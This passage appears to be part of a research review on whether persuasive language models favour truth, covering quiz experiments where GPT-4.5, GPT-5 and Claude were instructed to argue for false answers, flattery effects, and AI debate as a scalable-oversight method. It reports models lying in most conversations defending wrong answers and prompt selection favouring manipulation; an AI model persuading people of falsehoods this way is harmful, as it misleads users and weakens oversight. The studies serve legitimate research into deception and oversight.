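Rebuttals also work when little is known about an event, though perhaps less well. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, a rebuttal lowered belief in theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points. Almost nothing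 was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on urging caution and asking questions. These results aren't directly comparable with the 11 to 13 points for GPT-4o, because these participants already believed the theories and the change was measured against a control group.

Neither of these studies had a model argue for the false belief. A shortage of facts limits an honest persuader much more than one that can invent them. Falsehoods may therefore have the greatest advantage in the first days after an event, when few facts are known, but this remains untested.

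## Quiz questions with one right answer

When people are unsure of an answer, a language model can talk them into the wrong one about as easily as the right one. Jones and colleagues found this in four experiments with quiz questions, which allow a cleaner test than conspiracy theories because some conspiracy theories may be true. But the truth had an advantage among people who were confident of their first answer, mostly because those who were right were harder to persuade.

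### The four experiments

Fifteen of the thirty questions were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. Each had two possible answers. For one, students had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. It falls. Students got about half the questions right, which is no better than chance.

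Participants first answered all thirty questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the adviser built up a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

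| Experiment | Listeners | Persuader | Were listeners told the right answer after each conversation? | Question in the last conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were unsure of |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | No | One they were unsure of |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5, in conversation or as a one-line hint | About half were | The one they were most confidently right about |
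| 4 | 263 adults recruited online | GPT-5 or another participant | Yes | One they were confident of, rightly or wrongly |

### Listeners who were unsure

The last conversation of Experiment 1 is the most direct test of a truth advantage. The team randomly chose either a question the listener had answered correctly or one they had answered incorrectly, so the model argued for the false answer to about half the listeners and for the true answer to the rest. It convinced 76% of listeners when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

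The evidential value is 76/82, or about 0.93. If true and false positions are equally common, a listener convinced by the model has a 48% chance of believing the true answer. With only about 60 conversations on each side, the difference has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the true ratio could be somewhat above 1 or well below it. The model's success probably gave an observer almost no evidence about which answer was right.

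The conversations made listeners much more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share with the right answer went from 51% to 47%. Experiment 2 also found no truth advantage on the last question.

### Listeners who were confident

In Experiment 4, listeners were on average 90% confident in their original answer to the last question. GPT-5 convinced 78% of them when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives an evidential value of 1.24. The difference was just short of statistical significance. Human persuaders convinced 65% when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, for an evidential value of about 2. The truth advantage looks larger for people than for GPT-5, but that difference is also within the margin of error.

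Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments, choosing those in which a model disagreed with the listener and its track record could not have distorted the comparison. When the models were right, they convinced 81% of listeners, compared with 71% when they were wrong. The next table shows how the estimates depend on the listener's confidence.

| Confidence in original answer | Convinced when the model was right | Convinced when it was wrong | Truth advantage | Evidential value |
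|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point | 1.01 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points | 1.28 |

Confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade, but had little effect on people who were wrong. Stubbornness alone wouldn't explain this difference, because it would protect right and wrong answers equally. Many of the people who were confidently right probably had good reasons that held up when the model challenged them.

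Even so, the model talked most people who were confidently right out of their answers. Confidence was also a poor sign of being right. People were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who consult a chatbot are usually unsure, and the truth had no advantage with unsure people.

Participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability got more questions right, but they did not seem harder to persuade. People who liked thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

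*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment in which people rated news headlines before and after reading a short explanation by GPT-3 of why each was true or false. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones. When an explanation defended a false headline, people who said they knew the topic well ended up believing the headline more than others did. This is consistent with the quiz results, because feeling knowledgeable about a topic is different from being confident of a particular answer.

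### Conversations and bare hints

The truth advantage also seems to depend on the model arguing for its answer. In the early rounds of Experiment 3, among listeners who got no feedback, the model won over 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare hints won over 25% when right and 32% when wrong, so the right answers were not more believable in themselves.

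This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models that argued for right answers in those rounds had been right every time, so their track record could have helped them. Track records made no detectable difference without feedback, but in the first conversation, before any model had a track record, the gap was only 65% to 59%.

Conversation can favour the truth by leading a model to give up a false position. Across the experiments, the models gave up in 8% of the conversations where they were defending a wrong answer, and in only one of 1,467 where they were defending a right one. When a model gave up, its success rate with listeners who had disagreed fell from 71% to 8%. Without these conversations, the pooled truth advantage shrinks from ten points to about eight and is not quite significant, though the effect of confidence becomes slightly stronger.

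This advantage may be disappearing, since listeners have fewer chances to see a bad argument fail when a model sticks to its instructions. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, whereas GPT-4.5 gave up in 4.6% of its conversations defending wrong answers to the same questions.

Models made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a wrong answer, compared with 7% when defending a right one. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations, a total that includes those with human persuaders, contained paltering alone, meaning misleading statements but no false ones. The prompt explicitly allowed lying, so the models had little reason to avoid false statements.

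Listeners were also more likely to be convinced if the model complimented them in its first message, even after the team accounted for how the listener had opened the conversation. The team did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

### Persuaders who believed the other answer

The human persuaders in Experiment 4 had answered the questions themselves before the team assigned them a side. About half the time, they had to argue against their own answer. The table shows how often they succeeded in the last conversation.

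| Persuader's own first answer | Assigned the true answer | Assigned the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the assigned answer | 56% | 43% |
| Different from the assigned answer | 74% | 26% |

People did worst when they argued for a false answer after getting the question right themselves. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it mentally or socially difficult to argue well for something they believe is false.

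But disbelief alone can't explain the table, because people did best when they argued for a true answer they had first rejected. Perhaps they saw why the answer was right while defending it, and could then explain it to someone who had made the same mistake. The 74% may also be a fluke, since each cell contains only about 30 conversations. Jones and colleagues also report that people defended true answers about equally well whether they had first got the question wrong (57%) or right (55%), which suggests the persuader's belief matters mainly when the assigned answer is false.

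Models may likewise argue better for the answers they already lean towards, which in the quiz were always the true ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using 145 moral and opinion questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models each question several times to find out which side each favoured. The models then argued both sides against each other, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. All four did better when arguing for the side they favoured.

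This doesn't show that their arguments were better. Haiku chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever model was defending it, so its own leanings probably decided many of the debates. If it shared the other models' leanings, as models trained on similar text often do, their favoured side would win even with equally good arguments. When Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare individual arguments from the same model, GPT-5 rated the arguments against that model's leaning as clearer and more relevant. A better test would use factual questions that a model reliably gets wrong, and measure whether it argues better for its wrong answer or for the right one.

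### Claude against paid human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used easier questions and got a result that at first looks very different. American participants took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the team randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned bonuses. In one conversation, Claude falsely claimed that Charles Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship.

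Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%, so Claude was more persuasive in both cases. The 43-point gap between Claude's two figures overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because many quiz takers would have answered correctly anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so a persuader who stayed silent would have "succeeded" about 70% of the time when assigned the right answer and 30% when assigned the wrong one.

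The fair comparison is with the people who took the quiz alone. Quiz takers got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, so

truth advantage = (82.4 − 70.2) − (70.2 − 55.1) = 12.2 − 15.1 = −2.9 points

This is well within the margin of error. The next table shows the same calculation for other questions and persuaders. A follow-up study included DeepSeek v3 and replaced the questions about future events with ones about finance and conspiracy theories.

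| Persuader and questions | Gain in accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Loss when arguing for the wrong one | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, all questions | 12.2 | 15.1 | −2.9 |
| Claude, without the 12 easiest | 15.3 | 10.9 | +4.4 |
| Claude, without forecasts | about 14 | about 19 | about −5 |
| Paid humans, all questions | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3, follow-up questions | 8.3 | 17.5 | −9.2 |

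Whether the overall effect on accuracy is positive or negative depends on which questions are included. As Liu and colleagues point out, when 70% of people are already right, accuracy can fall much further than it can rise. This makes persuasion towards the truth look weaker than it is, and it may explain much of DeepSeek's negative result. Some questions were so easy that almost nobody needed help, such as one asking whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong.

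A simple model allows for this by assuming that every quiz taker either knew the answer and could not be persuaded otherwise, or guessed. If 70.2% were right without help, then 40.4% must have known the answer, 29.8% guessed right and 29.8% guessed wrong. In every hundred people, Claude's arguments for the right answer then corrected 12.2 of the 29.8 wrong guessers, or 41%. Its arguments for the wrong answer misled 15.1 of the 29.8 right guessers, or 51%. Real quiz takers don't divide so neatly, but the result resembles the one for unsure listeners in Experiment 1, where truth had no advantage either.

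The two studies agree more than their raw success rates suggest. Jones and colleagues counted only listeners who initially disagreed with the model, while the other study also counted everyone who already knew the answer. The quiz takers also had money at stake, which may have made them more careful, and they faced an older model. Neither study tested both models on the same questions, so we can't tell how much the choice of model matters.

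Human persuaders had a large truth advantage in Experiment 4 but none in the quiz with bonuses. In that quiz, the team told persuaders the right answer to every question of fact, so those arguing for a wrong answer usually knew it was false. They still lowered accuracy as much as those arguing for right answers raised it. This is evidence against the idea that people are generally bad at arguing for what they know is false, although they may struggle when the listener is confident of the right answer.

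### Track records and feedback

People who can't tell true arguments from false ones might still learn which advisers to trust. Jones and colleagues found that people learned this only when someone told them the right answers. The table shows how often the model won the last conversation, depending on whether it had been right or wrong in all four earlier ones.

| Listeners | Feedback after each conversation | Model previously always right | Model previously always wrong |
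|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confidently right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confidently right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

In Experiment 3, the model argued for a false answer in every final conversation, so both figures in the last row are the share of people it talked out of a correct answer they had been sure of. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the model's influence. The difference between 38% and 48% is not significant, so the row doesn't show that people preferred an adviser that had always been wrong.

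Feedback protected people from a model that was always wrong, but it made them more vulnerable to a wrong answer from a model that had previously been right. After people had seen the model proved right four times, it talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% without feedback. A model that is nearly always accurate could therefore mislead its users very effectively when it is wrong.

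People's trust in the models was high from the start, and they lost it only when feedback showed that the model was wrong. In first conversations, GPT-5 convinced 83% of the listeners who disagreed with it. A good track record did little for human advisers, perhaps because they often explained even right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a right answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

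Listeners sometimes noticed that an adviser was unreliable but still followed its advice. In Experiment 1, they gave the model that had always been wrong an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just followed its advice. They also rated it about equally likely that the model was making mistakes and that it had been instructed to mislead them.

The easier quiz suggests that people can sometimes learn without feedback. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate when arguing for right answers showed no significant decline. Quiz takers followed Claude less after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had remained at least 80% confident of the right one. An easy question can serve as feedback because people can recognize a wrong answer, such as Lassie Armstrong,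 and see that the adviser is unreliable. The questions in the other study were much harder, and listeners who doubted the model could not tell that their doubts were justified.

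## Two models debating a story the judge cannot read

In the quiz experiments, no one contradicted the model. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) added an opponent and found that more persuasive models then led judges to more correct answers. When a model argued alone, greater persuasiveness had the opposite effect. The strongest model tested was GPT-4-Turbo, from 2023, so the experiment is dated. It still matters because it is the source of the claim that persuasive skill can help judges find the truth, and because it suggests what conditions that requires.

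### How debate and consultancy work

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which the judges were unlikely to have read. They kept only questions that every earlier reader had answered correctly with unlimited time but that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story. Each question had two answers, the right one and the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting.

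In a debate, two models read the story and argue for opposite answers. They receive nearly identical prompts, and neither prompt reveals which answer is right. They simultaneously write opening arguments of up to 150 words each. In each of the next two rounds, they read everything written so far and write again. The judge, a person or another model, sees only the question, the two answers and the debate, and then picks an answer.

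The debaters can quote the story. A program checks whether the quoted words appear in the story, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and labels each quotation as verified or unverified. The team told judges to trust only verified quotations. A verified quotation may still not support the debater's answer.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone for an assigned answer, correct half the time, and the judge can question it. The consultant could write 300 words per round, so judges read about as much as in a debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had introduced consultancy as a worst case of training models on human approval, where people reward answers that merely sound true. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept a single model's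 answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge, except that an ordinary chatbot usually chooses its own answer.

### Making debaters more persuasive and rating them

The team didn't retrain the models to persuade. It improved their arguments at the time of answering, in two ways.

The first was to choose the best of several drafts. A debater wrote up to 32 versions of its argument. Another model stood in for the judge, also without having seen the story. It read each draft beside a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong", and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was correct. The draft that led to the highest estimate went into the debate. In one example, the estimate was 99.98% for one draft and about 95% for another. The reward model in the study of 19 political persuaders selected replies in a similar way.

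In the other method, a critic that had read the story wrote up to 16 critiques of an argument, another model picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote its argument. This helped, but less than choosing among drafts did. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains from extra drafts levelled off at about 16 drafts.

By applying these methods to four models in varying amounts, the team created 20 debaters and entered them in a tournament. Each debater faced four others and argued both sides of every question. The team converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is

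win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

Debaters with equal ratings should each win half the time. The team set the rating of Claude 2.1, without extra drafts or revision, at 0. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts scored 141, so it should beat that version of Claude about 69% of the time. A developer can calculate these ratings without knowing the right answers, and so could use them to improve debaters on questions that nobody can yet answer.

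### How accurate the judges were

The table shows how often judges chose the right answer when the persuader was GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | About 89% |

The main test with people used 47 questions and 21 judges, whom the team selected for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Two of the human figures are less directly comparable, because the 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions and the 89% comes from the dataset's original readers, who had a somewhat harder mix of questions. Still, people who read only a debate did nearly as well as people who read the story.

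These accuracies also reveal the truth advantage. If a consultant convinces a share p of judges when it is right and a share q when it is wrong, and both cases are equally common, then

accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2, so truth advantage = p − q = 2 × accuracy − 1

For the model judge, the truth advantage was 8 points in consultancy and 52 in debate. For human judges, it was 56 points in consultancy and 76 in debate. A debate judge must choose one of the two sides, so the evidential value is accuracy divided by error rate, which is about 3 for the model judge and 7 for human judges.

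Even the lone consultants had a much larger truth advantage with human judges than the quiz models did, perhaps because labels showed the judges which quotations were real. The model judge had the same labels but gained little from them in consultancy. Khan and colleagues noticed that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to, and that they preferred longer arguments even when they were worse.

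### Whom greater persuasiveness helped

To find out whether persuasive skill helped right answers more than wrong ones, the team gave each debater one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Debaters were generally more persuasive with the right answer, and the gap between the two ratings was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings.

The team then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a new set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Both sides were equally skilled, and the judge's accuracy was the win rate of the side with the right answer. By the Elo formula, an accuracy of 76% therefore corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for arguing the right answer.

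The pattern held for all three judge models. Human judges were also less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, which both had lower ratings than GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was similar with those two debaters, even though the two models' ratings were far apart, so ratings from model judges are only a rough guide to what persuades people.

In consultancy, choosing among more drafts helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and judges became less accurate. The same happened in the earlier invented example, where the newer model convinced more listeners but was a worse guide to the truth.

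Khan and colleagues suggest that post-training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Arguments for wrong answers therefore had more room to improve, and choosing among drafts could find deceptive approaches that worked. But the debaters had received the same post-training, so the most likely reason debate had a different result is that each debater faced an opponent.

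Part of the link between persuasiveness and accuracy may come from better reading instead of more persuasive writing. A debater's rating depended more on which model it used than on drafts or revisions, and a more capable model probably understands the story better and finds better evidence. Choosing among drafts from the same model is a cleaner test, and it did make judges more accurate, but the link was weaker when the model choosing the drafts was different from the judge.

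### Why quotations and an opponent favour the right answer

A persuader defending a wrong answer can invent evidence or leave out evidence that contradicts the answer. Verified quotations make it much harder to invent evidence. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out.

A debater can still mislead the judge with verified quotes, which is a form of paltering. If it leaves out a sentence that settles the question, its opponent can quote that sentence. A consultancy has no opponent, so the judge has to ask for evidence without knowing whether it exists. When the consultant offers no contrary passage, the judge can't tell whether it left one out or the story contains none.

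The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. The team read all 161 cases in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. More skill would help debaters choose better quotations, but it would also help consultants hide evidence.

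In another test, the model judge saw only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, it was most accurate with only quotations, least accurate with only arguments, and in between with both. The quotations therefore helped the judge find the right answer, and adding the debaters' own words to them made it less accurate. Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations. In this experiment, debaters seem to have become more persuasive largely by presenting more real evidence.

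Model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds of debate, and further rounds made the weaker ones less accurate. Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. These results suggest that debate helps simply by showing the judge the evidence each side would have preferred to leave out. Irving and colleagues had argued that it would work because each lie has to survive further questioning.

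### Tests where debate helped less

Debate had already failed with the same kind of question. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write one argument for each of two answers, but the arguments did not make judges more accurate. They added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges who read both rounds were right 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those who saw no arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

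Those judges could look at the story for up to five minutes, so they depended less on the debaters. The comparison group also saw the quotations and lacked only the arguments built on them, so the experiment tested whether arguments add anything to quotations. Its result is consistent with the later finding that most of the benefit came from the quotations.

Michael and colleagues got the first positive result by hiding the entire story from the judge and using skilled human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 as the persuader, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

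| Persuader | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Skilled people | 84% | 74% |

Replacing GPT-4 with people, who were better persuaders, raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. Khan and colleagues later found the same pattern among models. In consultancies where the wrong answer was defended, GPT-4 fooled judges only 13% of the time, while people fooled them 40% of the time.

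*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested how far the result extends, using nine kinds of question, including mathematics, logic and college-level science. Only three involved a text that the judge could not see. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a harder test is to compare debate with no help at all. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone. When everyone had the same information, the benefit was small or absent. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no significant gain, and the weakest judge did worse than alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro also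 did worse when it judged copies of itself.

The link between persuasiveness and truth was also weaker. On every type of question, debaters were more persuasive when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. But this advantage was only slightly larger for more persuasive debaters when the judge couldn't see the text, and showed no clear trend when the judge could. Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini's persuasiveness rating without making judges significantly more accurate.

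Kenton and colleagues also looked at consultancies in which the model defended the answer it would have given anyway, as a chatbot normally does. The model was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on their type. Judges were about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong, so its success in convincing them was almost no evidence that it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected its wrong answers much more often, but also rejected somewhat more of its right ones.

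Khan and colleagues also reported negative results in an appendix. When there was no hidden text, a GPT-4 judge was less accurate with debates between copies of GPT-4 than with simpler methods on nine of ten standard tests. Stronger debaters did not help Claude 2 as a judge either. The team suspected that judges who can work out an answer themselves may ignore the debate, and that the models of the time were poor at weighing arguments.

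In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) interpret the gains with hidden stories as coming partly from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. They tested newer models on programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, which again suggests that most of the benefit comes from hearing an independent second view. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people can also gain from debates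 without a hidden text.

### The objection to the title

Soon after the paper came out, some readers objected that the word "leads" in its title presented the finding as a general rule. The experiment showed only that debating with more persuasive models led to more truthful answers on one reading test. They worried that people who read only the title, including policymakers, would conclude that persuasive AI is good for the truth. The abstract drew a similar complaint because it did not make clear how much the result depended on the hidden text.

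Khan and colleagues replied that they had tried to keep the abstract short, agreed that debates about a hidden passage are a narrow test, and promised to add caveats. One version of the abstract now limits the main result to "the QuALITY comprehension task", but the version in the conference proceedings does not, and the title is the same in both. They are more careful in the paper's discussion, where they acknowledge that the debaters had more information than the judge but not greater reasoning ability, and that the result depends on verified evidence. They also warn that the models' training had inclined them towards honesty, so debate may not work as well with models that are more willing to deceive.

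The objection is fair, especially given Google DeepMind's results. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate, asks in what way debaters know more than the judge. When the judge can't read the story, the debaters know facts that they can quote. A judge who can't follow a difficult proof needs a different kind of help, which a quotation checker can't provide. Sandra Wachter, who studies law and ethics at Oxford, adds that the tests had clear right answers, unlike many questions that people argue about.

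It is also unclear whether the result would hold under stronger pressure to persuade. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of hidden-story debate, but repeatedly kept the most persuasive prompts and had a model write variations of them. In one test, the prompts' persuasiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's accuracy. However, that test used only ten questions, and it included a group of prompts that the team had deliberately kept bad, which probably strengthened the correlation. In an example run of 20 selection rounds, prompts that relied on logic and data led for most of the run, but prompts that told the model to lie or manipulate overtook them in the last two rounds. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers should not select for persuasiveness alone. Training a model to win debates would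 apply even more pressure than selecting prompts.

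## Debates about science before people and weaker models

A debate between two models can help people find the right answer even when there is no hidden text to quote. But it helps much less than it did with the stories, and it doesn't reliably help model judges. The main evidence is an October 2026 study in which Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about science and technology. The judges were 507 people and eight models that score lower than Opus 4.5 on general tests.

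### Broad beliefs and narrow questions

The questions covered ten developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. For each, the team wrote a pair of broad statements, one true and one false, then ten narrower pairs. On supersonic aircraft, the broad question was whether anyone has built planes that can reliably fly faster than sound. One narrower question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest.

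Two copies of Opus 4.5 each wrote three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, the copy defending the truth pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976. The other copy wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The team told participants not to look anything up, and no program checked the debaters' claims.

The copy of the model arguing the false side had to stay consistent with the broad false statement. This rule kept the two debaters from converging on the same claim in different words, but it also made the false side defend a large falsehood. A real deceiver could choose a smaller one, so the results may somewhat overstate how well debate works.

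The team wrote the statements without having experts check them, and at least one answer is debatable. They labeled as true the claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Why the team measured beliefs first

A judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have already known it. Carro and colleagues therefore asked people for their answer to the narrow question, and their confidence in it, before and after the debate.

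They also asked which broad statement each person believed. They aimed for equal numbers on each side and randomly dropped some responses where one side was too large. This let them count both the errors that debate corrected and those it created. Balanced groups also avoid the lopsided starting point of the quiz with bonuses and make experiments easier to compare. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

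### What happened to people's answers

The headline result comes from 92 of the participants. Another 80 took part in a consultancy with a single copy of Opus 4.5.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right afterwards | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57, then 73 | 58, then 68 |

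The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Of the people who were wrong at first, 35% switched answers, compared with 11% of those who were right. If some people had just picked again at random, the debate group's accuracy would also have risen a little, because it started below 50%, but right and wrong answers would have been equally likely to change.

The lone persuader changed many people's minds, but toward the correct answer about as often as away from it, so they became no more accurate. It also raised their confidence more than debate did.

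The difference between the two groups is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. The groups' final scores differ by nine points, with a margin of error of about 15. Debate looks clearly better only after adjusting for the groups' different starting points.

The truth advantage here, calculated with the same formula as for the story debates, was 15 points in debate and about zero in consultancy, compared with 76 and 56 points for the stories. Winning a debate had an evidential value of about 1.4, compared with 7 for the stories. The judges and debaters also differed, but a drop this large fits the earlier evidence about the quotations.

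Debate helped most when people's broad belief was false, raising their accuracy from 20% to 44%. Accuracy among people with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. Most people with the false belief still gave the wrong answer after the debate. The improvement was not significant within either half of the group alone.

After a debate, confident judges were right more often than judges overall. In a larger pool that included people from the group experiments, 74% of judges who were at least 75% confident were right, compared with 61% of all judges.

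The team also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. After the supersonic debate, for example, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People got 58% of these questions right, up from 51% on the earlier ones. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but 58% was not significantly better than chance.

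### Model judges

The same debates gave mixed results with models.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Of these judges, only Claude Sonnet 4 also took part in consultancies, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, a statistically significant drop.

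The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate. People started near chance and had more to learn. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would also explain why Khan and colleagues found such large gains for model judges that could not read the stories.

The three small models had a simpler problem. They weighed the arguments very little and tended to side with whichever came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true argument came first and 42% when it came second. Gemma was right 68% and 27% of the time. The team showed every debate in both orders, so this bias lowered the models' average accuracy.

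The team prompted model judges to hold the broad false belief so that they would start out wrong. Debate improved some judges' accuracy, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. But GPT-5.2's fell from 17% to 6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%, so the debate seemed to strengthen their false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may partly reflect which instruction each model gave more weight.

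### Juries of several judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of 216 people by sorting them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and counting each group's majority answer. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. These were the highest final scores for human judges in the study.

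Part of this gain is arithmetic. If three judges each have a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.45 this gives about 0.43, and for p = 0.60 about 0.65. A majority vote is less accurate than one judge when judges are usually wrong, and more accurate when they are usually right. Debate moved people from usually wrong to usually right, so voting amplified the improvement. The individuals in these groups improved by 13 points and the groups by 19. Voting is therefore useful if the debate works, but would be harmful if the debate misled most judges.

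Discussing a debate after reading it did not detectably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, small groups read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, which was not a significant increase, and was 62.2% after the discussion, though their confidence kept rising. Among people who discussed the debate with two models, each defending one of the answers, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is also within the margin of error.

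Juries of models did no better. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority-vote accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant change, and using seven copies didn't help. Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Each copy had been assigned a belief, and the true belief was in the majority on half of the juries, so we would expect accuracy near 50% if each copy kept its belief.

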